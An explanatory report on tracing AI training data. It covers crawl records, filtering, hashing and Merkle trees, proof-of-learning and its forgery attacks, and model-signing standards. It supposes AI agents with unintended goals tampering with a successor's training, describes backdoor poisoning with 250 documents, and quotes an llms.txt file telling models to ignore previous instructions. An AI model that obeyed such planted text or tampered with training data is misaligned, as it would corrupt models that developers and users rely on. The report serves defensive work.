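# Data provenance in AI training: what can be traced, what cannot, and what classified-network practice offers

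## How training data is collected and what a provenance record contains

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who has held it. Lineage is the record of which programs cleaned, cut or translated the data after collection, or merged it with other data. People use the terms loosely, and the IBM definition that RAND's *Data Provenance* quotes covers both. Both matter in AI because a language model acquires its behaviour from the text it trains on. Anyone who can alter that text has some power to alter the model, and a developer with no record of where the text came from will struggle to rule out tampering.

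Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses trillions of words, many of them from the public web. Post-training then uses smaller, chosen datasets to shape how the model answers and what it refuses. Developers can more easily keep good records of data they chose or commissioned than of text that a program gathered automatically. Militaries and intelligence agencies face a similar problem because they have to decide which outside files to allow onto classified networks, which they keep separate from the internet. Some of their practices might carry over to AI training.

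### From web page to training text

Collection of training data usually starts with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large sample of the web and gives the copies away. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, reporting on a 2025 Atlantic investigation, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the developers that train on the archive.

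A crawler requests a page and writes the response into a WARC file, the standard container for web archives. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, a guide to the archive's catalogue, uses the record for the organisation's own "Get Started" page as an example. The record gives the web address, the time of capture (19:21:09 UTC on 16 October 2025), the server's IP address, the file type, the language, the name of the archive file that holds the copy, and the copy's position in that file. It also gives a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. None of these fields identifies the page's author. The catalogue lists another capture of the page from two days earlier with a different hash, so something in the file had changed. The hashes don't show what changed, and a new date in the footer would have been enough to produce a different hash.

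*WARC 1.0*, the International Internet Preservation Consortium's format specification, makes hashes optional and sets no convention for storing the certificate by which a secure website identifies itself. Anyone who reads the archive later therefore has to trust the crawler's record of where a page came from. The copy may also be incomplete, because Common Crawl cuts off files at 5 mebibytes.

Next, a program strips out menus, adverts and code and keeps the text. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version (*Web Archiving File Formats Explained*, 2024), but many developers extract text from the raw pages with other tools. Different tools can produce different text from the same page. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a method for organising web text, used two tools because the first did not reliably recover details such as the publication date. The original hash covers the page as the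 server sent it, so it cannot verify the extracted text. To keep that text traceable to the original page, a developer has to record the tool and its version and compute a new hash of the output.

Few developers publish what happens after that in as much detail as *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its counts show how little of the crawled web reaches a model. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

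| Stage in Olmo 3 | What remained |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion documents |
| After rule-based filters for spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion documents |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion documents |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion documents |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion documents |
| Web pool, sorted by topic and quality | 8 trillion tokens |
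| Web pool plus papers, code and other sources | over 9 trillion tokens |
| Final pretraining mix | 5.9 trillion tokens |

To remove exact copies, a program hashes every document and discards any whose hash matches an earlier one. *CuraWeb* (2026) did this across twelve years of crawls and cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Hashing every document in a web-scale collection is therefore already routine, though its purpose is to avoid training on the same text repeatedly.

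When developers remove duplicates, the rule for choosing which copy to keep also determines which web address survives. If the same article appears on several sites with different headers and footers, Olmo 3's developers keep the most recently crawled copy. The CORTEX team, which matches copies by a fingerprint of the main text, keeps the earliest. Under the Olmo 3 rule, the surviving address may well belong to a site that copied the article long after it was first published. Unless the developer saves the discarded addresses, the record of where else the text appeared is lost.

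Quality filtering comes next, and AI models increasingly do it. For Olmo 3, a small classifier scores each document by its resemblance to examples of good text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) adapted two larger language models for the job. These scores can be misleading. NVIDIA's team found, after training of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) had begun, that its classifiers had given high scores to machine-translated adverts and small talk.

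Then the developer decides how much of each source to use. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to set the proportions. It also repeated the best web pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. A provenance record is incomplete without the number of copies of each page, since a page that appears seven times has more chances to influence the model than one that appears once.

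Finally, a tokeniser converts the text into numbers, one for each token. The training program then shuffles the documents and packs them into sequences of fixed length, which is 8,192 tokens for Olmo 3. These sequences do not record the web addresses their text came from, so tracing them requires a separate index that has been preserved through every earlier step. Even the Allen Institute, which is unusually open, describes the mixes it released as reconstructions of the data its training runs sampled.

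### Other inputs and their sizes

Olmo 3's training set is small by current standards. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 25 trillion tokens. JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on 20.7 trillion, and most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 22 trillion. Developers choose whether to publish such totals, which reveal little about where the data came from. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of pretraining disclosure, therefore treats size, languages, subject areas and outside access to the data as separate items, and gives no credit for a description as broad as "internet data".

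Some training data comes from sources other than a general crawl. The Allen Institute ran its own crawler for academic papers and gathered 238 million PDF documents, of which 108 million remained after filtering. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA collected 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub, the code-sharing site, with a stated cut-off of 30 September 2025. Licensed collections, such as a publisher's archive, are supplied under contract, so the developer at least knows whom to ask about them.

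Post-training uses example answers that people write and ratings they give to a model's answers. It can also use conversations and feedback from users. In their guidance *AI Data Security* (May 2025), the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partner agencies ask organisations to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data. Users can influence pretraining too. The Olmo 3 quality classifier learned to recognise good text partly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

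Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model wrote, has grown fastest in importance for provenance. K2-Horizon's developers report training on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them unchecked. They did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code, because strict checking would have removed too much variety. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had a model rephrase web pages from 110 crawls, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. A useful record of a rephrased page names the person who published the original, the model that rewrote it, and the prompt. There can also be a legal reason to keep such records. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA dataset generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models, and anyone who distributes a model trained on it takes on obligations under both licences.

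### Three separate questions

People who ask about a dataset's provenance may want to know who made it, whether it has changed since they received it, or whether it is safe to train on. They can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

Some websites publish an llms.txt file, a short guide to their pages for language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of them. One, from jrwren.dev, is titled "LLM Training Policy", and its summary contains instructions for any model that reads it to ignore its previous instructions, act as a dog and fetch a second file from the site. The archive holds the file and its hash, so anyone can confirm later that the copy has not changed since the crawl. The hash doesn't show who wrote the text. The record names a domain, but the owner, a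 colleague, a piece of software or an intruder could have put the text there. (Software templates produced about 68% of the files in the collection, and 287 files still contained markers that ChatGPT leaves in copied answers.) A matching hash also doesn't show that a file is safe for a model to read. The instructions in this one were evidently a joke, but a file containing a serious attack would pass the same check.

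Provenance systems rely mainly on four tools, the simplest of which is the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one, so a developer who records the hash on receipt can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. This check works only if the original hash is stored securely, because someone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash leaves no mismatch. It also depends on the hash method. Common Crawl uses SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed two different files with the same hash, while the CuraWeb team used the stronger SHA-256.

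To sign a file digitally, the holder of a secret key computes a mark from the file, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly these contents, but not who wrote them. NSA similarly warns that a consumer cannot determine whether media content is "true" from content credentials alone, which are signed labels on media files. For training data, the agency recommends signing the original version and having each revision signed by the person who made it.

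A manifest lists every file in a dataset with its hash and source. One signature covers the whole list, and comparing the dataset with the manifest shows whether any files are missing or extra.

An append-only log is a record that people can add to but cannot change without detection. Typically each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone other than the log's keeper must hold a copy of the latest entry, because otherwise the keeper could rewrite the whole log undetected. Merkle trees, which arrange hashes in layers, let a checker verify the log without reading all of it. NSA recommends a signed append-only log for recording changes to data, but acknowledges that organisations may sometimes need to delete old material.

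Engineers often use "integrity" to mean only that data has not changed without authorisation since a stated moment, which hashes can test. The US intelligence community's definition, which the NSA guidance quotes, is much wider and includes provenance. Under it, integrity is how far people can trust data "due to its provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformance with business rules. A second sentence uses the narrow sense for data on the move, which must be data that "has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE", a non-person entity such as a program. A supplier with matching hashes could therefore promise "data integrity" in good faith while meeting only the second sentence.

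### Who might tamper with the data

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect attacks mainly from states, insiders, terrorist groups and AI agents whose goals differ from what their developers intended. For provenance, who the attackers are matters less than whether they act before or after the data is received.

Outsiders can publish harmful text before the developer hashes the training data. They need no access to the developer's systems, only a page that a crawler will visit, and the developer then hashes their text like any other. A matching hash therefore doesn't show that the text is safe, and the record can't establish who wrote it if they used a false name or somebody else's site. However, outsiders cannot be sure that their text will survive the filters. They can sometimes influence post-training too. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax bad answers out of a model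 and then rate them highly.

Suppliers also act before the buyer receives the data, but they have more control over what arrives. A supplier can misdescribe where a collection came from or add harmful examples to it, then sign the result with a valid key. The data will pass the integrity check even though its stated origin may be false or its contents unsafe. NSA suggests that buyers require a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. This is worth having, but it cannot cover a compromise nobody has found yet.

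An intruder who breaks in after receipt can alter the stored data. Hashes and signatures handle this case best. The next check will expose the change if the reference hashes and signing keys are stored where the intruder cannot reach them. If the intruder gets those as well, the altered data will pass the check.

Employees are harder to guard against because their changes may be authorised. Someone whose job is to add training examples can add bad ones, sign them properly and leave an accurate entry in the log. The change was authorised, so the formal answer to the second question is still reassuring, but the answer to the third is wrong. The same person may also be able to enter a false source. Investigators can at least find a name in the log. Banerjee and Aarne think post-training is especially exposed because an insider can study the filters and write examples that get past them. They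 also suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text.

An AI system working in the pipeline can leave all three questions unanswered, because it may write the data, edit other people's data with full permission, and score the result for safety. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with unintended goals could tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. A more ordinary failure, such as a hidden instruction in a web page that misleads a filtering model, could do similar damage. A signature from the pipeline would show which system handled the document but little about why it made its choice.

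These questions require different kinds of evidence. Mathematics can establish what a matching hash implies, but only an audit can find out whether anyone kept the hashes or filled in the source fields truthfully. Field measurements can show how easily a stranger can take over a web address, and controlled experiments can test whether harmful text gets through filters and changes a model. For classified networks, the evidence consists largely of rules and official reviews. Rules show what an institution required of its staff, but further evidence is needed to show that they kept anything out.

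## What cryptography can prove about a dataset and a training run

A developer who publishes a single 32-byte hash can later prove that a given document belonged to a collection of a billion, without revealing the others. The tools for this are old and reliable. Proving that a model was trained on that collection and nothing else is much harder, and the tools for it are still mostly research prototypes.

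### Committing to a dataset

A Merkle tree reduces a whole dataset to one hash. Take four documents, A, B, C and D, and a hash function H.

1. Hash each document to get a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D).
2. Join these hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
3. Join p and q and hash them to get the root, r = H(p, q).

The developer publishes r. To prove later that C was in the dataset, the developer gives a checker C, d and p. The checker hashes C to get c, hashes c with d to get q, hashes p with q, and compares the result with r. A match means that C was in the dataset when the developer computed r. Faking a match would require two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for a strong hash function such as SHA-256.

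Proving that one document is in a set of four takes two hashes. Doubling the set adds one layer to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a set of N documents takes about log2 N hashes. For a billion documents, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. For the 9.7 billion documents that remained in Olmo 3's web data after deduplication, it would be 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

The tree can cover provenance fields as well as text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) hashes every training example together with its source, its licence and a hash of the code that prepared it. Nobody can edit the licence field without changing the root, but a licence that was wrong when it was first entered will still match the root.

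An ordinary Merkle tree is less useful for showing that a document is absent. If the developer sorts the documents by hash and an auditor confirms the order, two neighbouring entries prove that no document in the tree has a hash between theirs. This rules out only exact copies, because a version with one extra space has a different hash and may be elsewhere in the tree.

### Stopping later changes to the record

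A published root is little use if the developer can quietly replace it. Public append-only logs address this. Websites already depend on such logs through Certificate Transparency, which lets anyone inspect logs of the certificates that sites use to identify themselves.

The same four-part tree shows how such a log works. Suppose entries A and B were logged yesterday and C and D were added today, each the root of one version of a dataset. The log's operator published p yesterday and r today. The operator can prove that today's log still begins with yesterday's entries by handing over q, because hashing p with q gives r. An operator who had altered A overnight could not find a q that gives r when hashed with p. Outsiders who keep the published roots also need to compare them with one another, since a dishonest operator could show one history to an auditor and another to everyone else.

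Akgül and colleagues propose that a notary record the root of the data, a hash of the starting model and a hash of the training rules before training begins. A developer who commits only afterwards can choose a dataset that fits its claims. Even a developer who commits early could log several datasets and later point to the most convenient one, so an auditor should ask about every entry the developer made.

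Signatures on these records may have to last for decades. A large quantum computer could forge signatures based on RSA or elliptic curves, so the NSA guidance advises developers to sign training data with quantum-resistant methods. One of the main replacements, ML-DSA, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized it in August 2024. In its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026), the agency said it had assessed new research on lattice cryptography and remained confident in its standards. Quantum computers threaten hashes less, so a well-kept log would still show which signatures existed before anyone had a machine that could forge them.

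### Spot checks and full re-hashing

An auditor with limited time may want to check a random sample of records. If a fraction f of the records has been altered, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one altered record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that sampling becomes less useful against small amounts of poisoned text as datasets grow. In one set of experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a dataset of a billion documents contained 250 altered ones, f in the formula would be 0.00000025, and 10,000 checks would have about a 0.25% chance of finding at least one of them.

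| Share of records altered | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 250 in a billion | about 12 million |

These figures assume that the checker always recognises an altered record. That is reasonable when the checker compares hashes, but optimistic when a person reads documents looking for anything suspicious.

There is little reason to sample when checking hashes. Olmo 3's final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens comes to roughly 24 terabytes, at about four bytes a token. A single processor core running at a gigabyte a second could hash it all in under seven hours. Re-hashing everything finds all 250 altered documents, provided they were altered after the first hash.

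### Replaying parts of a training run

A dataset's root does not show what the training program read. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold training data, gives the example of a developer who trains a model first on privately scraped text and then on the trust's data. The developer can truthfully prove that the trust's dataset exists and that the model was trained on it, but the trust wants proof that no other dataset was used first.

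An auditor could repeat the whole training run and compare the results, but this would take as much computation as the original. Proof-of-learning is meant to let the auditor repeat only a small part. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed it, in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done by rented computers.

It depends on how training works. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and training changes them in many small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples, calculates which change to the weights would reduce the model's error (the gradient), and moves the weights slightly in that direction:

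new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

The developer saves the weights every k steps, and logs which examples went into each batch, their hashes and the training settings. The developer then encrypts this record for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The auditor first examines the starting weights, which must either pass a statistical test for randomness or come with a proof of their own. For each pass through the data, the auditor then picks the largest changes between saved weights and reruns those stretches on the logged examples. A stretch passes if the rerun ends close enough to the developer's next saved weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition for the whole log as

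d(W(i+1), g(W(i), x(i))) ≤ ε for every entry i,

where W(i) is a set of saved weights, x(i) the logged data, g the training procedure, d a measure of distance and ε the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest changes because honest training mostly changes the weights in small steps, whereas a fake record is likely to contain a jump. If one pass takes 10,000 steps and the developer saves every 100, checking the five largest changes means rerunning 5% of the training. The saved copies can also take a lot of storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thousand copies need 14 terabytes. The method has no fixed minimum size for the additions it can catch. Extra data goes undetected if it falls in a stretch the auditor skips, or if it moves the weights by less than the tolerance.

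The auditor needs a tolerance because two runs of the same steps rarely produce identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the chip, the software and the timing. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so tiny differences build up.

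Forgers can exploit this allowance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described fake records that took far less computation to produce than training, although later work found that the attack succeeded only when the saved weights were far apart, which the auditor can forbid. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues produced a forgery that needed less computation and worked even when the saved weights were close together. The forger takes the finished weights, draws a straight line to them from an invented starting point, and saves closely spaced points along the line as false checkpoints. The forger also logs a learning rate close to zero, so the weights barely move when the auditor reruns a stretch. The next false checkpoint is also very near, so the two agree within the tolerance.

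Fang and colleagues tried this on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, the image classifiers that Jia and colleagues had used. The fake records passed even when the auditor checked every update. This is a serious failure for provenance because the forger can fill the data fields with random values. A second attack defeated the rule of checking the largest changes by making those changes valid.

A tolerance that shrinks with the size of each update stopped all the attacks known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks and concluded that a proof would require solving open problems in learning theory.

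### Fixing the data order before training

Jia and colleagues only had to make forgery take as much computing as training the model, because a thief would then gain nothing from it. A developer with something to hide may be willing to use that much computing. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. It requires that a false account of the data fail verification however much computing the developer can realistically use. Their protocol is a collection of tests that makes lying harder, but they do not claim that it meets this goal.

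1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes with a 32-bit random number, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. The seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents.
3. The developer trains the model, saves the weights at regular intervals, and gives the auditor the data, code, settings and saved weights.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
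5. The auditor tests a sample of documents from each segment of the run for signs that the model had just learned them.
6. The auditor reruns any suspicious segments, along with some chosen at random.

Changing one bit of one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order. If a developer later swaps in a more innocuous dataset, the saved weights won't match the order that dataset produces. The seed also prevents the trick in the data-trust example, because the developer cannot start from a model already trained on private data.

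The fifth step uses a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models. They define memorisation of a document as the model's average loss (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) on held-out documents minus its loss on that document, so a high value means the model predicts the document unusually well. Memorisation jumps just after the segment that contains the document and then fades, but there is no jump if the developer invented the checkpoint.

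The auditor reruns a segment and divides the gap between the reported and rerun weights by the average distance the weights moved, so taking tiny steps no longer helps a forger.

| Deception | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joining two training runs and hiding the start of the second | A sudden large change in the weights, and no memory of the earlier segments |
| Inventing checkpoints between real ones | No jump in memorisation at the expected point |
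| Leaving out declared data | Too many declared documents without a jump |
| Adding undeclared data | An unusually large change in the weights, then a mismatch when the auditor reruns the segment |

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (weights). They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

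The test for missing data divides the share of declared documents with an unusually small jump by the same share among held-out documents, which the model never trained on. The ratio should be low if the model trained on all the declared documents and close to 1 if it trained on none of them. In the experiments, the test distinguished complete segments from ones missing 5% of their data, the smallest omission tried. The ratio gives only an upper limit on how much is missing, so the auditor has to rerun the segment to confirm an omission.

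Undeclared data is harder to find because the auditor does not know which documents to test for. When Choi and colleagues added 5% extra text from GitHub to one segment, memorisation tests did not detect it, but rerunning the segment did. Each segment held about 490 million tokens, so the addition was roughly 25 million. By comparison, 250 documents of a thousand tokens each would make up about 0.05% of a segment. The team acknowledges that its method does not handle small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

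They estimate that the audit would take 1.3% of the compute used in the original training if the auditor samples 1% of the documents. That excludes rerunning segments of the training, the step that confirms added data. Rerunning one of the 18 segments would take a further 5.6%. If half the segments contained undeclared data, rerunning three at random would have about a 90% chance of including an affected one. If only one segment were affected, and no unusual weight change pointed to it, the chance would be 17%.

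The protocol also requires the developer to know all the data in advance, or at least to receive it in large fixed batches. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces much of its training data as it learns from its own attempts. The auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, as well as access to the developer's most closely guarded files. Choi and colleagues suggest keeping those files on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

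### Making runs exactly reproducible

If an auditor could repeat training exactly, the tolerance could be zero. A single undeclared document would then cause a mismatch in any segment the auditor reran.

Some of the variation is easy to remove. Akgül and colleagues fixed the number of processor threads, switched on deterministic settings in the software libraries and disabled automatic tuning, which helps when both sides use the same kind of machine. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, obtained exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU. They calculated at higher precision than needed and then rounded. When a value was so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the trainer recorded the direction and the auditor rounded the same way. They tested the method on GPT-2, with 117 million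 parameters, and on ResNet-50, both far smaller than current language models.

Exact runs also make disputes easier to settle. Two parties who have each trained the model can compare hashes of their saved weights, use binary search to find the first checkpoint where they differ, and rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one. With 1,024 checkpoints, the search takes about ten comparisons. But someone must first pay for a second full training run.

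An exact replay also requires the same data in the same order, as well as exact arithmetic. The Pythia developers published their data in training order, which is why Choi and colleagues could study those models. Olmo 3's released mixes are reconstructions, so they would not be enough for an exact replay.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that every training step followed the rules while keeping the data and the weights private.

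Akgül and colleagues built such a system for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The developer starts from the three published hashes, which cover the data, the starting model and the training rules. For each step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the update followed the rules, and that the step began with the weights the previous step produced. The system then combines the thousands of proofs into one. It uses whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum whatever order the numbers are added in, but it has to approximate some of the model's functions, which introduces a small error.

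To limit the computation, the system trains only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. Even so, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with up to four large GPUs. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another at rank 8 would take nearly 15 hours. Checking the final proof took about 0.18 seconds.

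If the system works as described, it would catch even one undeclared example in a batch, which is far better than replay with a tolerance can do. However, its guarantee covers only training from the starting model onward, not the pretraining that produced that model. The evidence is also thin. Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned or give its size, and their reference list has the wrong title for Fang and colleagues' paper. Their results need replication before anyone relies on them.

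*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids the heavy computation of proving each training step. An authority, such as a hospital, builds a tree over an approved dataset and signs its root along with a description. The provider fine-tunes a model, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and combines the differences with random-looking numbers derived from the signed record to produce a kind of fingerprint. When a user asks a question, the provider proves that the signature is valid, that the subtraction and the fingerprint are correct, and that the proof belongs to that question and its answer.

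None of these statements shows that training on the approved data changed the weights. A provider could obtain a valid signature for the hospital's dataset, train on something else, and calculate a correct fingerprint from the resulting weights. The formal definition of a forgery does not cover this case, because it counts only proofs that contain a record the authority never signed. ZKPROV therefore cannot guarantee that it would catch any amount of undeclared data, even a complete substitution. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining it with a separate proof of training, which would link the weights to the approved data but bring back much of the computation that ZKPROV avoids.

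The system was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on 800 biomedical examples. It is unclear how long the system takes to produce a proof. One set of results gives 1.45 seconds for 32 layers, and another gives the same time for a test with three datasets and eight layers. A comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds.

### Statements signed by a chip

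Secure hardware replaces some of this mathematics with trust in a manufacturer, which builds a secret key into each chip. When a program loads into a protected area called an enclave, the chip hashes the program. The chip can then sign an attestation containing that hash and any values the program adds, such as the root of the dataset it read and the hash of the weights it produced. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the program's hash with that of a training program whose code the auditor has already reviewed. If that program accepts only documents with valid inclusion proofs, it will reject any undeclared document.

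This works only if the maker is honest, the key stays secret and the reviewed code has no serious mistakes. The protection must also cover every chip that can change the weights. Namazi and colleagues point out that enclaves remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as timing or power use. The draft Security Level 5 (SL5) standard for AI developers includes requirements for chips.

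Akgül and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3–6% when they added an enclave. The enclave protected only the software that selected examples and enforced the settings, while the gradients stayed outside it. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much attestation would slow a whole training run on a large cluster.

### The limit common to every method

Suppose two datasets contain the same bytes, including an article with a journalist's name on it. The journalist wrote the article in one case, and an impostor wrote it in the other. Both datasets have the same Merkle root. Training on either one with the same settings gives the same model and supports the same proofs, because every calculation starts from the same bytes. A checker who sees only these results cannot tell the two cases apart, however much computing power they have.

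A signature could distinguish the journalist's article from the impostor's if the journalist signed hers with a key that the impostor did not have. Anyone checking the signature would still have to trust that the key was hers and that nobody had stolen it. A signature from the crawler's operator or the AI developer would not show who wrote the article, because neither saw it being written.

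## Provenance records in working pipelines and what they cost

Most provenance tools for AI come from the software industry, which needed a way to show what source code a released program came from. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), gives the example of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders used the company's update process to open backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. The paper argues that developers can adapt software provenance tools to models and datasets. So far this has gone furthest with finished models, while records of training data are rarer and harder to keep.

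### Record formats and their use

In-toto is a format for signed records of the steps in a process. An attestation identifies a file by its hash and records a claim about it, such as which program produced it and from what inputs. The pipeline's owner can also specify the order of the steps and who may carry out each one. A checker then compares the signed records with that plan. If the extraction step read a file that the crawling step never produced, the hashes won't match.

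SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how trustworthy such records are. It defines a "build" as a process that turns input files and settings into output files, so a job that filters web pages could count as one. SLSA's Build track has four levels. Level 0 requires nothing. Level 1 requires a record of how the output was made, which is useful for catching mistakes but "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2, a hosted service generates and signs the record, which exposes changes made after the build. At Level 3, the service also isolates jobs from one another and keeps the signing key away from the people who write the jobs. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, adds a separate track for writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025).

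For years, signing keys were a practical obstacle to signing models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, let people sign their uploads with GPG keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues report that few did, probably because managing keys took effort and signing slowed the upload. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job proves its identity with a login token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log, where the company can look for releases it did not authorise.

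The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, builds on both tools. Its library hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in an in-toto statement and signs the list. Google (2025) launched the first stable version of the library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format that June. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also integrated the format into Google's Kaggle, and IBM tells users how to check its signatures with version 1.1.1 of the library.

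NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so a valid signature shows only that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. For example, its signature on Meta's Llama 3.1 does not show what data Meta trained the model on, or what happened to the weights before NVIDIA signed them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. The library's developers plan for later releases to include signed records of how a model was made.

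Bills of materials list a product's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), which refers to version 3.0.1 of SPDX's AI specification, says that adoption of both formats remains limited, partly because people have to maintain the lists by hand. A bill of materials can also be wrong, since its author may simply type in the name of a dataset.

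The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is best known for signed labels on photographs and video. A text dataset has no room for an embedded label, so C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* puts the signed manifest in a separate file that points to the data. The manifest can list the hash of every file, with separate lists for training and test data. It can also list individual batches, because an attacker can harm a model by changing the order of its data. Each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) gets its own manifest, which names the previous checkpoint and the dataset as ingredients. The guidance is still rough in places. For example, its sample manifests give the same hash for a model's structure, weights and training data, which no real set of files would produce.

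Public records of training data remain uncommon. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit, counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that the metadata included a training dataset for 7.1% and a base model for 29.6%. Uploaders fill in these tags themselves. Developers that keep their weights private publish no signatures for outsiders to check, so outsiders can learn little from public evidence about those developers' internal records.

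### A gate that checks claims before a model is used

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that an organisation refuse to train on, fine-tune or deploy anything until a program has checked the claims that come with it. The paper defines six claims about training and six about release.

| Training claims | Release claims |
|---|---|
| Datasets, with versions or hashes and sampling rules | Name, version and hash, with an optional signer |
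| Training scripts, settings and code versions | File format, with a list of unsafe formats to reject |
| Software dependencies and environment | Whether the files include custom code |
| Optimiser, learning rate, batch size and seeds | Results of malware and package scans |
| Chip type, drivers and tools | Results of basic tests and security checks |
| Start and end times, log checksum and output hashes | Permissions needed, such as network access |

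The training claims are in-toto statements signed through Sigstore, and each contains the hash of the file it describes. If someone swaps in another file with the same name, the gate hashes the new file, finds no match and does not apply the old claims to it. The release claims go into a CycloneDX 1.6 bill of materials, together with the scan reports and signatures.

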